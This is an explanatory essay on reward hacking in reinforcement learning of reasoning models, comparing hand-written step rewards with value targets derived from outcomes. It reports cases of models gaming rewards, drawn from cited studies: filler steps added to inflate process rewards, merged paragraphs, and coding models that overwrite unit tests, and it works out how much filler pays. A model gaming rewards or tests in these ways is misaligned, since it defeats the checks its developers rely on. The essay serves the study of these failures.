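# Reward hacking of hand-designed step rewards in reasoning models, and whether value targets from final outcomes reduce it

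## Rewards, values and the claim to be tested

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest score records only whether the final answer is correct. Because this gives one number for a text that may run to thousands of words, designers often add rewards for intermediate steps. A model can learn to collect those rewards without getting better at solving problems. One proposed remedy is to score an intermediate state only by how often it leads to a correct final answer.

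Three consecutive even numbers add up to 48. What is the largest of them? A model might answer in three lines:

1. Call the middle number n. The numbers are n − 2, n and n + 2, and their sum is 3n.
2. 3n = 48, so n = 16.
3. The largest is 16 + 2 = 18.

The model is the policy, written $\pi$. Given the text so far, called the state, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). State $s_1$ is the problem alone, $s_2$ is the problem followed by line 1, and $s_4$ is the finished solution. A step $a_t$ is a piece of text that training treats as one action, here a line. Its probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The designer chooses where each step ends. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as a separate action.

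An outcome reward $R$ depends only on the final answer: 1 if it matches the reference answer, 18, and 0 if it does not. A step reward is any reward $r_t$ for an intermediate step. If a designer grants a tenth of a point per line, the solution above collects 0.3 on top of its 1. The return is the total from a given point to the end,

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

The return from every line of this solution is 1 with the outcome reward alone. Adding the bonus raises the return from the start to 1.3.

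The value of a state is the return that the policy can expect from there:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t\,].$$

When the only reward is a 0 or 1 for the final answer, this expectation is the probability of ending with a correct answer. Suppose the policy reaches 18 in 75% of fresh attempts, 80% of attempts that continue from line 1, and 90% of those that continue from line 2 (the rest don't add 2 and answer 16). Then $V(s_1) = 0.75$, $V(s_2) = 0.8$ and $V(s_3) = 0.9$. A value depends on both the text and the policy, so for a stronger model the same three states might all have a value of 0.99.

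The advantage of a step is the expected return after taking it, $Q(s_t, a_t)$, minus the value of the state before it:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

Line 2 raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9, so its advantage is +0.1. Suppose that one time in eight the policy miscalculates and writes n = 14 instead, and that it succeeds in only a tenth of those attempts. The error has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. Weighted by how often each line occurs, the two advantages sum to zero, because the value of a state is the average over what the policy does next.

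Training has no access to these true averages. It takes the return that a solution actually earned and subtracts a baseline $b(s_t)$, a quantity that may depend on the state before the action but not on the action itself. The estimated advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = G_t - b(s_t),$$

and the natural choice of baseline is an estimate of the value.

### From rewards to updates

The basic update rule, REINFORCE, follows the gradient

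$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Training makes a step more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. Without a baseline, a 0/1 reward would push up every step of every correct solution and never push any step down. A baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the common algorithms as pursuing this same objective and differing mainly in how they estimate advantages and limit updates.

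Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the return from each partial solution. In the standard recipe its target at every position is the final result, and training minimises the squared gap $(V_\phi(s_t) - R)^2$. PPO then builds advantages from one-step surprises:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

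At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus the value estimate at $s_t$. At lower λ, value estimates of later states partly replace the actual return, which is called bootstrapping. PPO also clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to a range around 1, which removes the incentive to change the policy a lot on one batch of data.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's:

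$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

If 12 of 16 solutions to the exercise reach 18, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. (The mean includes the solution's own reward, which departs slightly from the definition of a baseline, but this only shrinks the numerator by a factor of 15/16.) Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a mistake that gives n = 14 and later corrects it, the mistake and the correction both get +0.58. Manvi and colleagues open with a case like this, in which an accurate value function would penalise the mistake and reward only the correction.

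How much PPO relies on its value estimates can affect its results. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO on competition mathematics, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the usual default, and nearly matched it at λ = 1. This may be because the learned values were too inaccurate to replace real outcomes but did little harm as a baseline.

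### Why designers want step signals, and what goes wrong

A single final reward has to cover a lot of text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual actions, estimates that a typical solution takes about 500 tokens for school-level problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 averages around 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. At that length, a group of 16 solutions contains about 370,000 tokens but receives only 16 right-or-wrong verdicts. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter solutions. If all 16 attempts at a very hard problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A reward for partial progress would give feedback within long solutions and provide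 a learning signal when every attempt fails.

A hand-designed step reward also gives a model a new way to earn reward. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designers meant it to measure, or while harming it. In a well-known case from 2016, an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to loop through three of them and never finish the race. Reward hacking doesn't require intent, although the term suggests it, because training makes any behavior that earns an above-average return more probable. Rewards based on final outcomes can also be hacked. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists coding models that passed without a correct solution by overwriting unit tests or ending programs early.

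### Where a step's number comes from, and how training uses it

Discussions of step rewards often conflate two questions. One is where the reward comes from. It can come from a rule written by a designer, such as counting lines or matching keywords, from people who label steps as right or wrong, or from a second language model acting as judge. It can also be calculated by sampling rollouts, which are completions of the partial solution, and counting how many end correctly. A process reward model (PRM), a network that scores each reasoning step, may learn from any of these sources, and the term PRM doesn't specify which. Liu and colleagues note that some PRMs predict whether a step is correct, while others predict how likely it is to lead to a correct answer.

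Training can use step scores in three ways. It can add them up as reward, reward each step only for the difference between the score after it and the score before it, or leave the scores out of the reward and subtract them as a baseline.

| Source of the number | Summed as reward | Differenced from state to state | Subtracted as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's rule | Hand-designed step reward: every line or keyword that fits the rule adds to the return | A step earns the change in the rule's score | A crude forecast of the return; noisier updates, no extra reward |
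| Human labels | Every step with a good label adds to the return | A step earns the change in judged soundness | A poor fit, since soundness so far is not a forecast |
| Judge model | Every favourable verdict adds to the return | A step earns the change in the judge's confidence | Usable if the judge forecasts success |
| Rollouts and final outcomes | Every promising state adds to the return, however little it advances | A step earns the change in the chance of success | The value model in PPO |

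The bottom row shows how much the columns matter. If its values are exact, the states after the three lines have values 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and a designer who sums them gives a reward of 2.7. Adding a useless line after line 2, such as a restatement of the problem, leaves the chance of success at 0.9 but raises the sum to 3.6. The model receives a third more reward for writing filler, although every number came from final outcomes and no rule favoured length. If the designer instead rewards the change in value at each step, the original steps receive 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 0.25, and the filler receives nothing. If the values are used as a baseline, the return is 1 with or without the filler.

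*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, cites work that identifies summing step rewards as a primary cause of hacking with process reward models. That work substantially reduced hacking by crediting a step with the minimum of the rewards still to come instead of their sum. In the exercise, that minimum is 0.8 from the start, with or without the filler line.

### The claim: three premises and a conclusion

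The argument for outcome-derived value targets, meaning training targets computed only from the final correctness of completed solutions, runs as follows.

1. Hand-designed step rewards differ from success. Some solutions score higher on the rule without being any more likely to end correctly.
2. Optimisation finds the difference. Training on the rule raises the probability of those solutions.
3. Outcome-derived values contain no designer's preference about how to reason. They record only how often a partial solution ends well.
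4. Therefore they leave a model less to exploit.

A step-reward rule can clearly score a wrong solution above a correct one. Under the bonus of 0.1 points per line, a wrong solution of fourteen lines earns 1.4, while the correct solution above earns 1.3. The open questions are how large such mismatches between reward and correctness are for the rules designers actually use, and whether giving the rule a small weight keeps them harmless.

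The premise about optimisation is empirical. An update can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes, so the policy can't learn to exploit a loophole that never appears in its samples. Samples vary in length and in their use of stock phrases from the start of training, so loopholes that reward these features are easy to find. A loophole that requires elaborate and unusual text may take far longer to find, or may never be found.

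Although value targets are free of a designer's preference, as the third premise states, they still favour reasoning that the present policy can carry through to an answer the checker accepts, and lucky guesses count in full. Suppose the model had opened with a, a + 2 and a + 4. This set-up is just as valid, but if this policy makes more mistakes in the extra algebra, the state might have a value of 0.7 where the other opening had 0.8, and the value target would rank a correct line below the other opening. As Liu and colleagues put it, a logically correct step need not have a higher probability of leading to the correct answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish correctness, an evaluation of the reasoning so far, from value, a forecast of where it will lead, and studies suggest that the two could be orthogonal.

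The conclusion is only that outcome-derived values leave less to exploit, so some exploitation may remain. It is also too vague about how the values are used. The filler line earned 0.9 from correct outcome-derived values because the designer summed them, but it earned nothing when the same values served as a baseline. A network's estimate can also differ from the true value, and a policy under training can drift towards texts on which the estimate is wrong. Evidence that a learned value works well as a baseline therefore does not establish that it is safe as a reward.

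### What DeepSeek-R1 reported, and practice since

The best-known case for relying on final outcomes is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek-AI released in January 2025. In training, a math answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if not, and code was scored by test cases. A format reward of equal weight required the model to enclose its reasoning in designated tags, but DeepSeek-AI did not score the intermediate steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, so a sparse outcome reward was enough for a large gain.

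*DeepSeek-R1* says the laboratory avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning and because retraining them requires computing power and complicates the pipeline. The original wording, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), was a little softer, saying that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking".

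The report lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and raises three objections. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic annotation may be unsatisfactory and manual annotation does not scale. Finally, the report says that introducing a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The word "inevitably" is too strong for the support given, because the passage offers reasons but no measurements. The report also says that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and helping guided search, and it warns readers not to infer that the approach cannot work.

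In the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI used learned reward models for general tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the answer. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

These well-known reasons give only limited support to the argument for outcome-derived values, because they apply to learned judges of steps and not to hand-written rules. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with one such rule, a bonus for the share of words in the target language within the reasoning, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. The report also gives reasons to doubt learned values. A value model takes up about as much memory as the policy, and predicting the result from a partial solution becomes harder as solutions grow longer, because the model may later revise or contradict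 what it wrote early on. In an attempt at tree search, the value model meant to guide the search was also hard to train at a fine grain. DeepSeek-AI instead rewarded final outcomes and assigned no number to intermediate states, which is a different proposal from scoring those states by their outcomes.

Practice in 2026 still follows this pattern. Zhang finds that reinforcement learning for language models increasingly relies on sparse outcome rewards, even though researchers published dozens of finer-grained credit assignment methods between January 2024 and July 2026. Manvi and colleagues reported in November that most algorithms use a learned value function only as a baseline, and that more recent ones drop it entirely.

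## Rules that score reasoning steps, and the assumptions built into them

A hand-written reward rule measures something that a short program can find in a text, such as line breaks, particular words or strings from a model solution. None of these is the same as good reasoning, so the designer of any such rule has to assume that the feature accompanies good reasoning. This assumption is an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that the designer fixes before seeing any evidence. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell defined a bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their fit to the observed examples, and argued that a learner without one cannot generalise beyond those examples.

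Suppose two solutions, $y$ and $y'$, give the same final answer to the same problem, so their outcome rewards are equal. If a rule $f$ scores them differently, that difference is the rule's bias, and it comes from the designer's assumption. The rule makes an error when this assumption fails and $f(y) > f(y')$ although $y$ is the worse piece of reasoning. A rule that favours written-out arithmetic is biased on every problem, but it makes errors only where the arithmetic is wrong or irrelevant. Such a rule can help. If a small model calculates more reliably when it writes out its sums, the rule encourages this habit sooner than the outcome reward would.

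### Lines, keywords, key steps and paragraphs

The simplest rule counts lines. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) tests a version that splits the reasoning at line breaks, drops empty lines and gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none. This assumes that each line is a separate reasoning step. The paper describes the lines as "distinct", but the published code never compares them, so "Let me think about this" on three successive lines earns the full 3 points.

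Ahmadi and colleagues added the rule to fixed rewards for format and correctness. In the exercise about three even numbers that add up to 48, a well-formatted response gets 5 points for its format. The right answer, 18, adds 3 points, and the wrong answer 16 still adds 0.5 because it is within 20% of 18. The repeated line followed by 16 therefore earns 5 + 0.5 + 3 = 8.5, where the last 3 points are for the lines. A correct solution earns 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 if it takes one line and 11 if it takes three. The cap at three lines keeps the wrong solution's reward just below that of the one-line correct solution. Without the cap, the reward would grow with every repeated line.

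Hugging Face's open-r1, a public project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, includes a similar reward function. It counts markers such as "Step 1:", numbered lines, bullet points and the words "First,", "Next," and "Finally,", and gives a third of a point for each, up to 1. The response "First, I read the question. Next, I think. Finally, I answer 16" therefore scores 1 without showing any reasoning.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tried a keyword rule on multiple-choice medical questions. Half the score depends on whether the reasoning exceeds 20 characters, which "I would pick option C." does. Another 30% comes from a count of words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and the last 20% from numbered lists. The assumption is that orderly language reflects orderly thought. A response with no medical content could score very well, such as "1.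 First, read the case. 2. Then compare the options. 3. Therefore one of them fits. Finally, choose C".

Matching a response against a reference solution seems to measure the reasoning more directly. In *R1-VL*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this approach, called StepGRPO, to train models that reason about images. They had GPT-4 extract key steps from a reference solution and added equivalent wordings of each. If $k$ is the share of key steps that appear in a response, a correct answer earns $1 + 0.1k$ and a wrong one earns $0.1k$. A separate rule adds a full point if the response contains an image description, a rationale, numbered steps and an answer, in the expected order.

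The assumptions are that good solutions take the same route as the reference and follow one layout. If the key steps for the even-numbers exercise are 3n = 48, n = 16 and 16 + 2 = 18, a response in the right layout could read "3n = 48, so n = 16. Since 16 + 2 = 18 is too big, the answer is 16." The answer is wrong, but the response matches the layout and every key step, so it earns 1.1. A free-form solution could call the smallest number a, find 3a + 6 = 48 and a = 14, and correctly answer 18. It matches neither the layout nor any key step, so it earns only 1.0.

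Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report a gain on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, where their 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% with the step rules and 62.3% with an outcome reward alone. That 1.2-point difference is small, given that they list the same starting model at 61.2% in one place in their tables and 61.7% in another. The point for layout may have done little harm because the models had first learned from solutions in that layout. If every response in a group earns the point, it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

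Designers also write rules to make reasoning shorter. Step Pruner, which Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Token Length*, treats each paragraph as a step and penalises every paragraph beyond $S^*$, the smallest number in any correct response to the same problem. For a correct response with $S$ paragraphs,

$$R = 1 - \beta\,(S - S^*), \qquad \beta = 0.01 .$$

A single paragraph that runs "try 10, that gives 30, try 20, that gives 60, try 16, yes, so 18" avoids the penalty, while a clean derivation in three paragraphs loses 0.02. The models first cut redundant paragraphs but later exploited this by merging separate steps into long paragraphs, so Wu and colleagues stop training once the total length no longer falls.

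The evidence offered for using paragraphs as a proxy for reasoning steps is a correlation of 0.661 between the two counts, across 2,000 responses in which Gemini 2.5 counted the steps. Even taken at face value, that correlation means the number of paragraphs accounts for less than half the variation in the number of steps. The instructions to Gemini also explained how to find paragraph breaks and asked it to count short paragraphs, which probably made the two counts more similar.

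Still, this bias is less crude than penalising tokens, and it preserved accuracy better. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, Step Pruner cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response from 4,053 tokens to 1,353 and left accuracy at 92%. A token penalty cut the average to 598 tokens, but accuracy fell to 64%.

The size of $\beta$ suggests that the paragraph rule is a mild nudge beside the reward for correctness. Under GRPO this is often false. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only through the penalty, and standardising them gives

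$$A_i = -\,\frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)} .$$

When every response in a group has the same outcome, the weight $\beta$ cancels out of the advantages. If four correct responses have 1, 3, 3 and 3 paragraphs, their advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, whether $\beta$ is 0.01 or 0.0001. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that final lengths were similar across that range. At 0.1, where the penalty also competes with correctness in mixed groups, the models began merging paragraphs much earlier. A small weight therefore does not reliably keep a rule harmless, because the rule determines the entire update whenever the outcomes tie.

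### A search through fifty rules

Ahmadi and colleagues took the line-count rule from a broader experiment in which a language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, wrote the rules. In each of five rounds, Kimi K2 proposed ten reward functions in Python. For each function, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with 500 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Every training run also used the same fixed rewards for format and correctness. The researchers ranked the functions by the trained models' performance on the 1,319 test problems and gave Kimi K2 the ranking before the next round. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

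With the fixed rewards alone, the model reached an F1 score of 0.609. Adding the line-count rule raised it to 0.787, the best result for any single rule. A rule that checks whether the reasoning contains an arithmetic expression came second at 0.786. Most rules made little difference, scoring between 0.55 and 0.65, and the first round's average of 0.596 was slightly worse than adding no rule. Among the ten best rules, the four that scored only the reasoning averaged 0.759, while the two that scored only the answer averaged 0.695. The fixed rewards already covered correctness, so a second check on the answer added less. A combination of five rules, one from each round, reached 0.795, barely above the line-count rule alone.

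The F1 score sounds as if it adds information about format. Ahmadi and colleagues count correct answers as true positives (TP), wrong answers as false positives (FP) and responses without a readable answer as false negatives (FN). These three groups make up the whole test set, so with accuracy $a$ as the share of correct answers,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2a}{1+a} .$$

The score is accuracy on a different scale, so both give the same ranking. The line-count rule raised accuracy from 43.8% to 64.9%.

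Format still affects the scores, because a correct number outside the required tags counts as wrong. When the researchers accepted numbers found anywhere in the response, the line-count policy rose only to 66.9%, but a combination of three rules rose from 58.5% to 67.7%. They give no such figure for the fixed rewards alone, so part of the 21-point gain may come from learning where to put the answer. Meta's model card lists 77.7% on GSM8K for the same model before any of this training, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The conditions differ (the search used a compressed version of the model), but the rules may also have recovered existing ability more than they taught new reasoning.

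An audit of whether the model padded its working found an average of 6.1 lines per response, with 6.5 in correct responses and 5.5 in wrong ones. Lines in correct responses also contained arithmetic more often (63% against 51%). These results suggest that the model wasn't adding empty filler, but the test was lenient because the rule gave no points for a fourth line, so the model had no reason to pad beyond three. By the end of training, about nine in ten responses had at least three lines, so the rule gave nearly all of them the same 3 points and had almost no influence on the updates, which means any benefit came earlier.

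Three other rules wrecked the training:

| What the rule rewards | Assumption | F1 | Accuracy | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 for a correct answer after at most 30 words of reasoning, less after more | Brief reasoning is efficient | 0.059 | 3.0% | Wrote almost nothing, then an arbitrary number |
| −1 if the right answer appears in the reasoning, +1 if not | A model that writes the answer early has copied it | 0.105 | 5.5% | Avoided the right number, then guessed |
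| +3 for 100 to 400 characters of reasoning, −1 otherwise | Good solutions have a typical length | 0.172 | 9.4% | Broke off longer derivations |

All three assumptions sound sensible. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the collapses to strong penalties applied regardless of correctness, but they describe the 30-word rule as rewarding only correct answers.

The point values suggest that the collapses were of different kinds. Under the fixed rewards, a right answer is worth 4.5 points more than a clearly wrong one. A policy that shortens its reasoning to fit the 400-character limit gains 4 points per response. If its accuracy drops from 43.8% to 9.4%, it loses 0.344 × 4.5, or about 1.5 points. The total still rises, so this is reward hacking. A policy that hides the answer gains 2 points on the 43.8% of problems it would otherwise solve, an average of 0.9, but loses 1.7 as accuracy falls to 5.5%,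 so its total drops. The policy trained with the 30-word rule also received less total reward than ordinary solutions would have. (These last two comparisons leave out partial credit for near misses, which is unlikely to make up the difference.) Since neither collapse increased total reward, they may have happened because early updates made successes too rare for later training to correct the policy.

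The search is limited evidence that a crude rule can be harmless. The runs lasted only 500 steps, so an exploit that takes longer to find would not have shown up. The researchers chose the best of fifty rules on the same test problems they report, which inflates the winning rule's score, though probably by a few points and not by 21. They also never ran a structural rule without the rewards for correctness, and accuracy can depend heavily on those rewards. When Wu and colleagues removed the correctness reward from Step Pruner, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 8.8%.

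The paper also attributes the gains to the search's ranked feedback, because five rules drawn at random from the fifty reached an F1 of only 0.047. But that single draw included the 30-word rule, so the result mainly confirms that one bad rule can ruin a combination's score.

The results were less favourable in the medical experiments, where Kansal and Jha report that their keyword rule was unstable and often led to reward hacking, with reasoning that was not useful. In the clearest example, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% before reinforcement learning, 79.5% after training with a correctness reward, and 55.2% after training with a reward that combined correctness, keywords and two other rules.

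However, no run isolates the effect of the keywords, and one combination without them also fell, to 68.0%. Sampling only two responses per question may have made things worse, because GRPO's standardised advantages then have the same size however small the difference in reward. When both answers were right or both were wrong, one extra "therefore" could earn a response as large an advantage as a correct diagnosis would earn over a wrong one.

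Another hand-designed rule from the same experiments scored the reasoning by how many medical terms it included from a known chain of facts linking the question to its answer. Without any reward for correct answers, this rule brought the model to 79.3%, almost level with the correctness reward. It is just as biased as the keyword rule, and a model could exploit it by listing terms, but naming the relevant disease and drug has more to do with answering a medical question than writing "finally" does.

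### The case against built-in knowledge

The best-known evidence against building in human knowledge comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from games between strong human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Its network gave each position a value $v$ and was trained to match the final result $z$, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, by minimising $(z - v)^2$. PPO's value model learns from final answers in the same way. AlphaGo Zero received no reward for capturing stones or making good shape. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

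Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at winning. A model trained to reproduce the key steps of reference solutions could likewise match those steps better but reach fewer correct answers. In 2018 the team's AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. It won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program that then evaluated positions using hand-tuned terms for factors such as material and king safety.

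Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress then levels off, and general methods that use growing computing power overtake these systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the winning methods also contain plenty of human design. Convolutional networks, for instance, are designed on the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in an image.

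Sutton's claim is about the long run, so a rule could still help a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 500 steps on one graphics card. But the claim suggests that such a rule will matter less, or get in the way, as training scales up.

Board games also suit learning from results unusually well. Winning is the whole aim of Go, but a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through unsound reasoning. The rules of Go define a move, while someone has to decide where each step of written reasoning ends. In self-play the opponent is always about equally strong, so a player keeps both winning and losing as it improves. A mathematics problem has a fixed difficulty, and a model that fails every attempt learns nothing from it. Formal proof is closer to Go in one respect, because a proof checker can verify the whole argument. Language models also start with training on an enormous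 amount of human writing, so removing the step rules doesn't mean they learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) show in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* that learning from final results can fail badly when success is rare. They wrote puzzles that ask for the price of a restaurant dish, which can be worked out from a chain of price comparisons with other dishes. In half of the puzzles they removed a link, so the right answer was "Unknown". After GRPO training with a reward based on the final answer and a length term, all three models they tested got every unsolvable puzzle right and every solvable one wrong, the same result as always answering "Unknown".

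The researchers then added a complete reference solution to each group of attempts, so that every group contained a success. This raised the overall accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 99%. The reference solution provided built-in knowledge through an example, without scoring individual steps. The same model reached 97% when trained on easier puzzles first.

### Explicit rules and learned scorers

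A hand-written step rule is easier to inspect and repair than a trained network that judges steps, which has been the main alternative. The line-count function is about twenty lines of Python. Anyone can read it, notice that repeated lines count, and work out the most that a wrong solution could gain before training begins. It gives the same text the same score every time, and if it has a loophole, a designer can add a cap or a condition. Reading the millions of parameters in a network doesn't reveal its weaknesses in this way, and fixing a weakness means collecting new data and training again. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, where they reject process reward models as unstable and limited in accuracy and prefer rewards that a fixed procedure can calculate.

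But someone who can read a rule can't necessarily predict what training will do with it. Ahmadi and colleagues ran four automatic checks on every function to confirm that the code was safe to run and returned numbers in the right form, and the three destructive rules passed. Simple rules also tend to have simple loopholes, such as a merged paragraph or an extra list, which can turn up by chance in a policy's ordinary output. Fooling a learned judge may take stranger text. Rules can also score only what a program can check, which is one reason developers still rely heavily on human preference training for models trained with checkable rewards, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes.

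The procedure that Yue and colleagues prefer cuts the reasoning at words such as "however", "thus" and "wait", samples several answers from each cut, and rewards the change in the share of correct answers from one cut to the next. It does not reward keywords or layout. The rewards are calculated from final outcomes, but the designers chose the list of words and the minimum distance between cuts, and decided to leave the opening restatement whole. When accuracy stays flat for several steps and then jumps, another hand-written formula passes a discounted part of the credit back to the earlier steps. Step rewards derived from outcomes can therefore also contain a designer's assumptions about what counts as a step and how credit spreads between steps.

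## How a model collects step rewards without solving the problem

Learning agents exploited rewards for progress long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward during the half of each circle when it was heading towards the goal.

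*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example of the problem. A bicycle must follow a short path to a goal. Each move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so moving forward and then back earns 1 point and returns the bicycle to where it started. The bicycle can repeat this indefinitely but can collect the goal reward only once, so without a time limit or a discount on later rewards, the policy with the highest total reward never reaches the goal.

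### When filler pays

Written reasoning has the same loophole if a step that achieves nothing still earns something. Suppose training gives the final answer a weight $w$ and the step rewards a weight $\alpha$:

$$G = w R + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k .$$

If a filler step earns $c > 0$, then $n$ of them add $\alpha c n$. A wrong response made up entirely of filler overtakes a correct solution with step rewards totalling $S$ once

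$$\alpha c n > w + \alpha S .$$

The left-hand side grows with every step the model writes while the right-hand side stays fixed, so a larger $w$ only raises the number of filler steps needed.

With $w = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, a correct solution whose six steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.98 earns 5.56 for its steps and 5 for its answer, a total of 10.56. A response with no solution and 150 filler steps that score 0.13 each earns 19.5, even though 0.13 is a very poor score on a scale from 0 to 1. It passes the correct solution's total at the 82nd step.

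The model could also write the correct solution and add the filler, which would earn 30.06. But correctness matters little to the total, because 39 more filler steps add slightly more reward than a right answer does. When sampled responses differ by dozens of steps, length accounts for most of the difference in their rewards, and therefore for most of the update.

### The step rewards that halved a model's accuracy

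Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of this in language models, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with PPO on mathematics problems. A process reward model, trained on labels that the researchers generated with rollouts, scored each step between 0 and 1. As above, the weights were 5 for a correct answer and 1 for the step scores.

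During training, responses grew longer and contained more steps. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The response opens with "Understand pattern" (0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), which name stages of the work without doing any of it. Later steps consist of an emoji (0.20), "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The return was 146.42, which takes at least 142 steps even if the answer is right, because no step can score more than 1.

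Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell below that of the untrained model:

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.90% |
| Outcome only | 30.58% |
| Outcome and a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Outcome and step scores | 11.16% |
| Outcome and standardised step scores, after two epochs | 29.66% |
| Outcome and standardised step scores, after five epochs | 12.36% |
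| Outcome and clipped step scores | 30.30% |
| Outcome and step scores, clipped and differenced | 31.44% |

The 11.16% is the result after one epoch, a single pass through the training problems. Gao and colleagues report that early figure because the model got much worse later. The third row is a useful comparison. That score also came from a trained network, but the model received it only once per solution, so writing more steps could not multiply it. It neither helped nor did any harm, which suggests that the damage came largely from adding up the scores. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the two networks learned from different labels.)

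The fix that Gao and colleagues call clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With a clipping threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, as does every copy of it. A filler step that scores 0.13 gets −0.77, so 150 of them lower the return by 115.5. No step can add to the return, so a response can earn at most the reward for a correct answer. Gao and colleagues also tried rewarding the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, both alone and with clipping.

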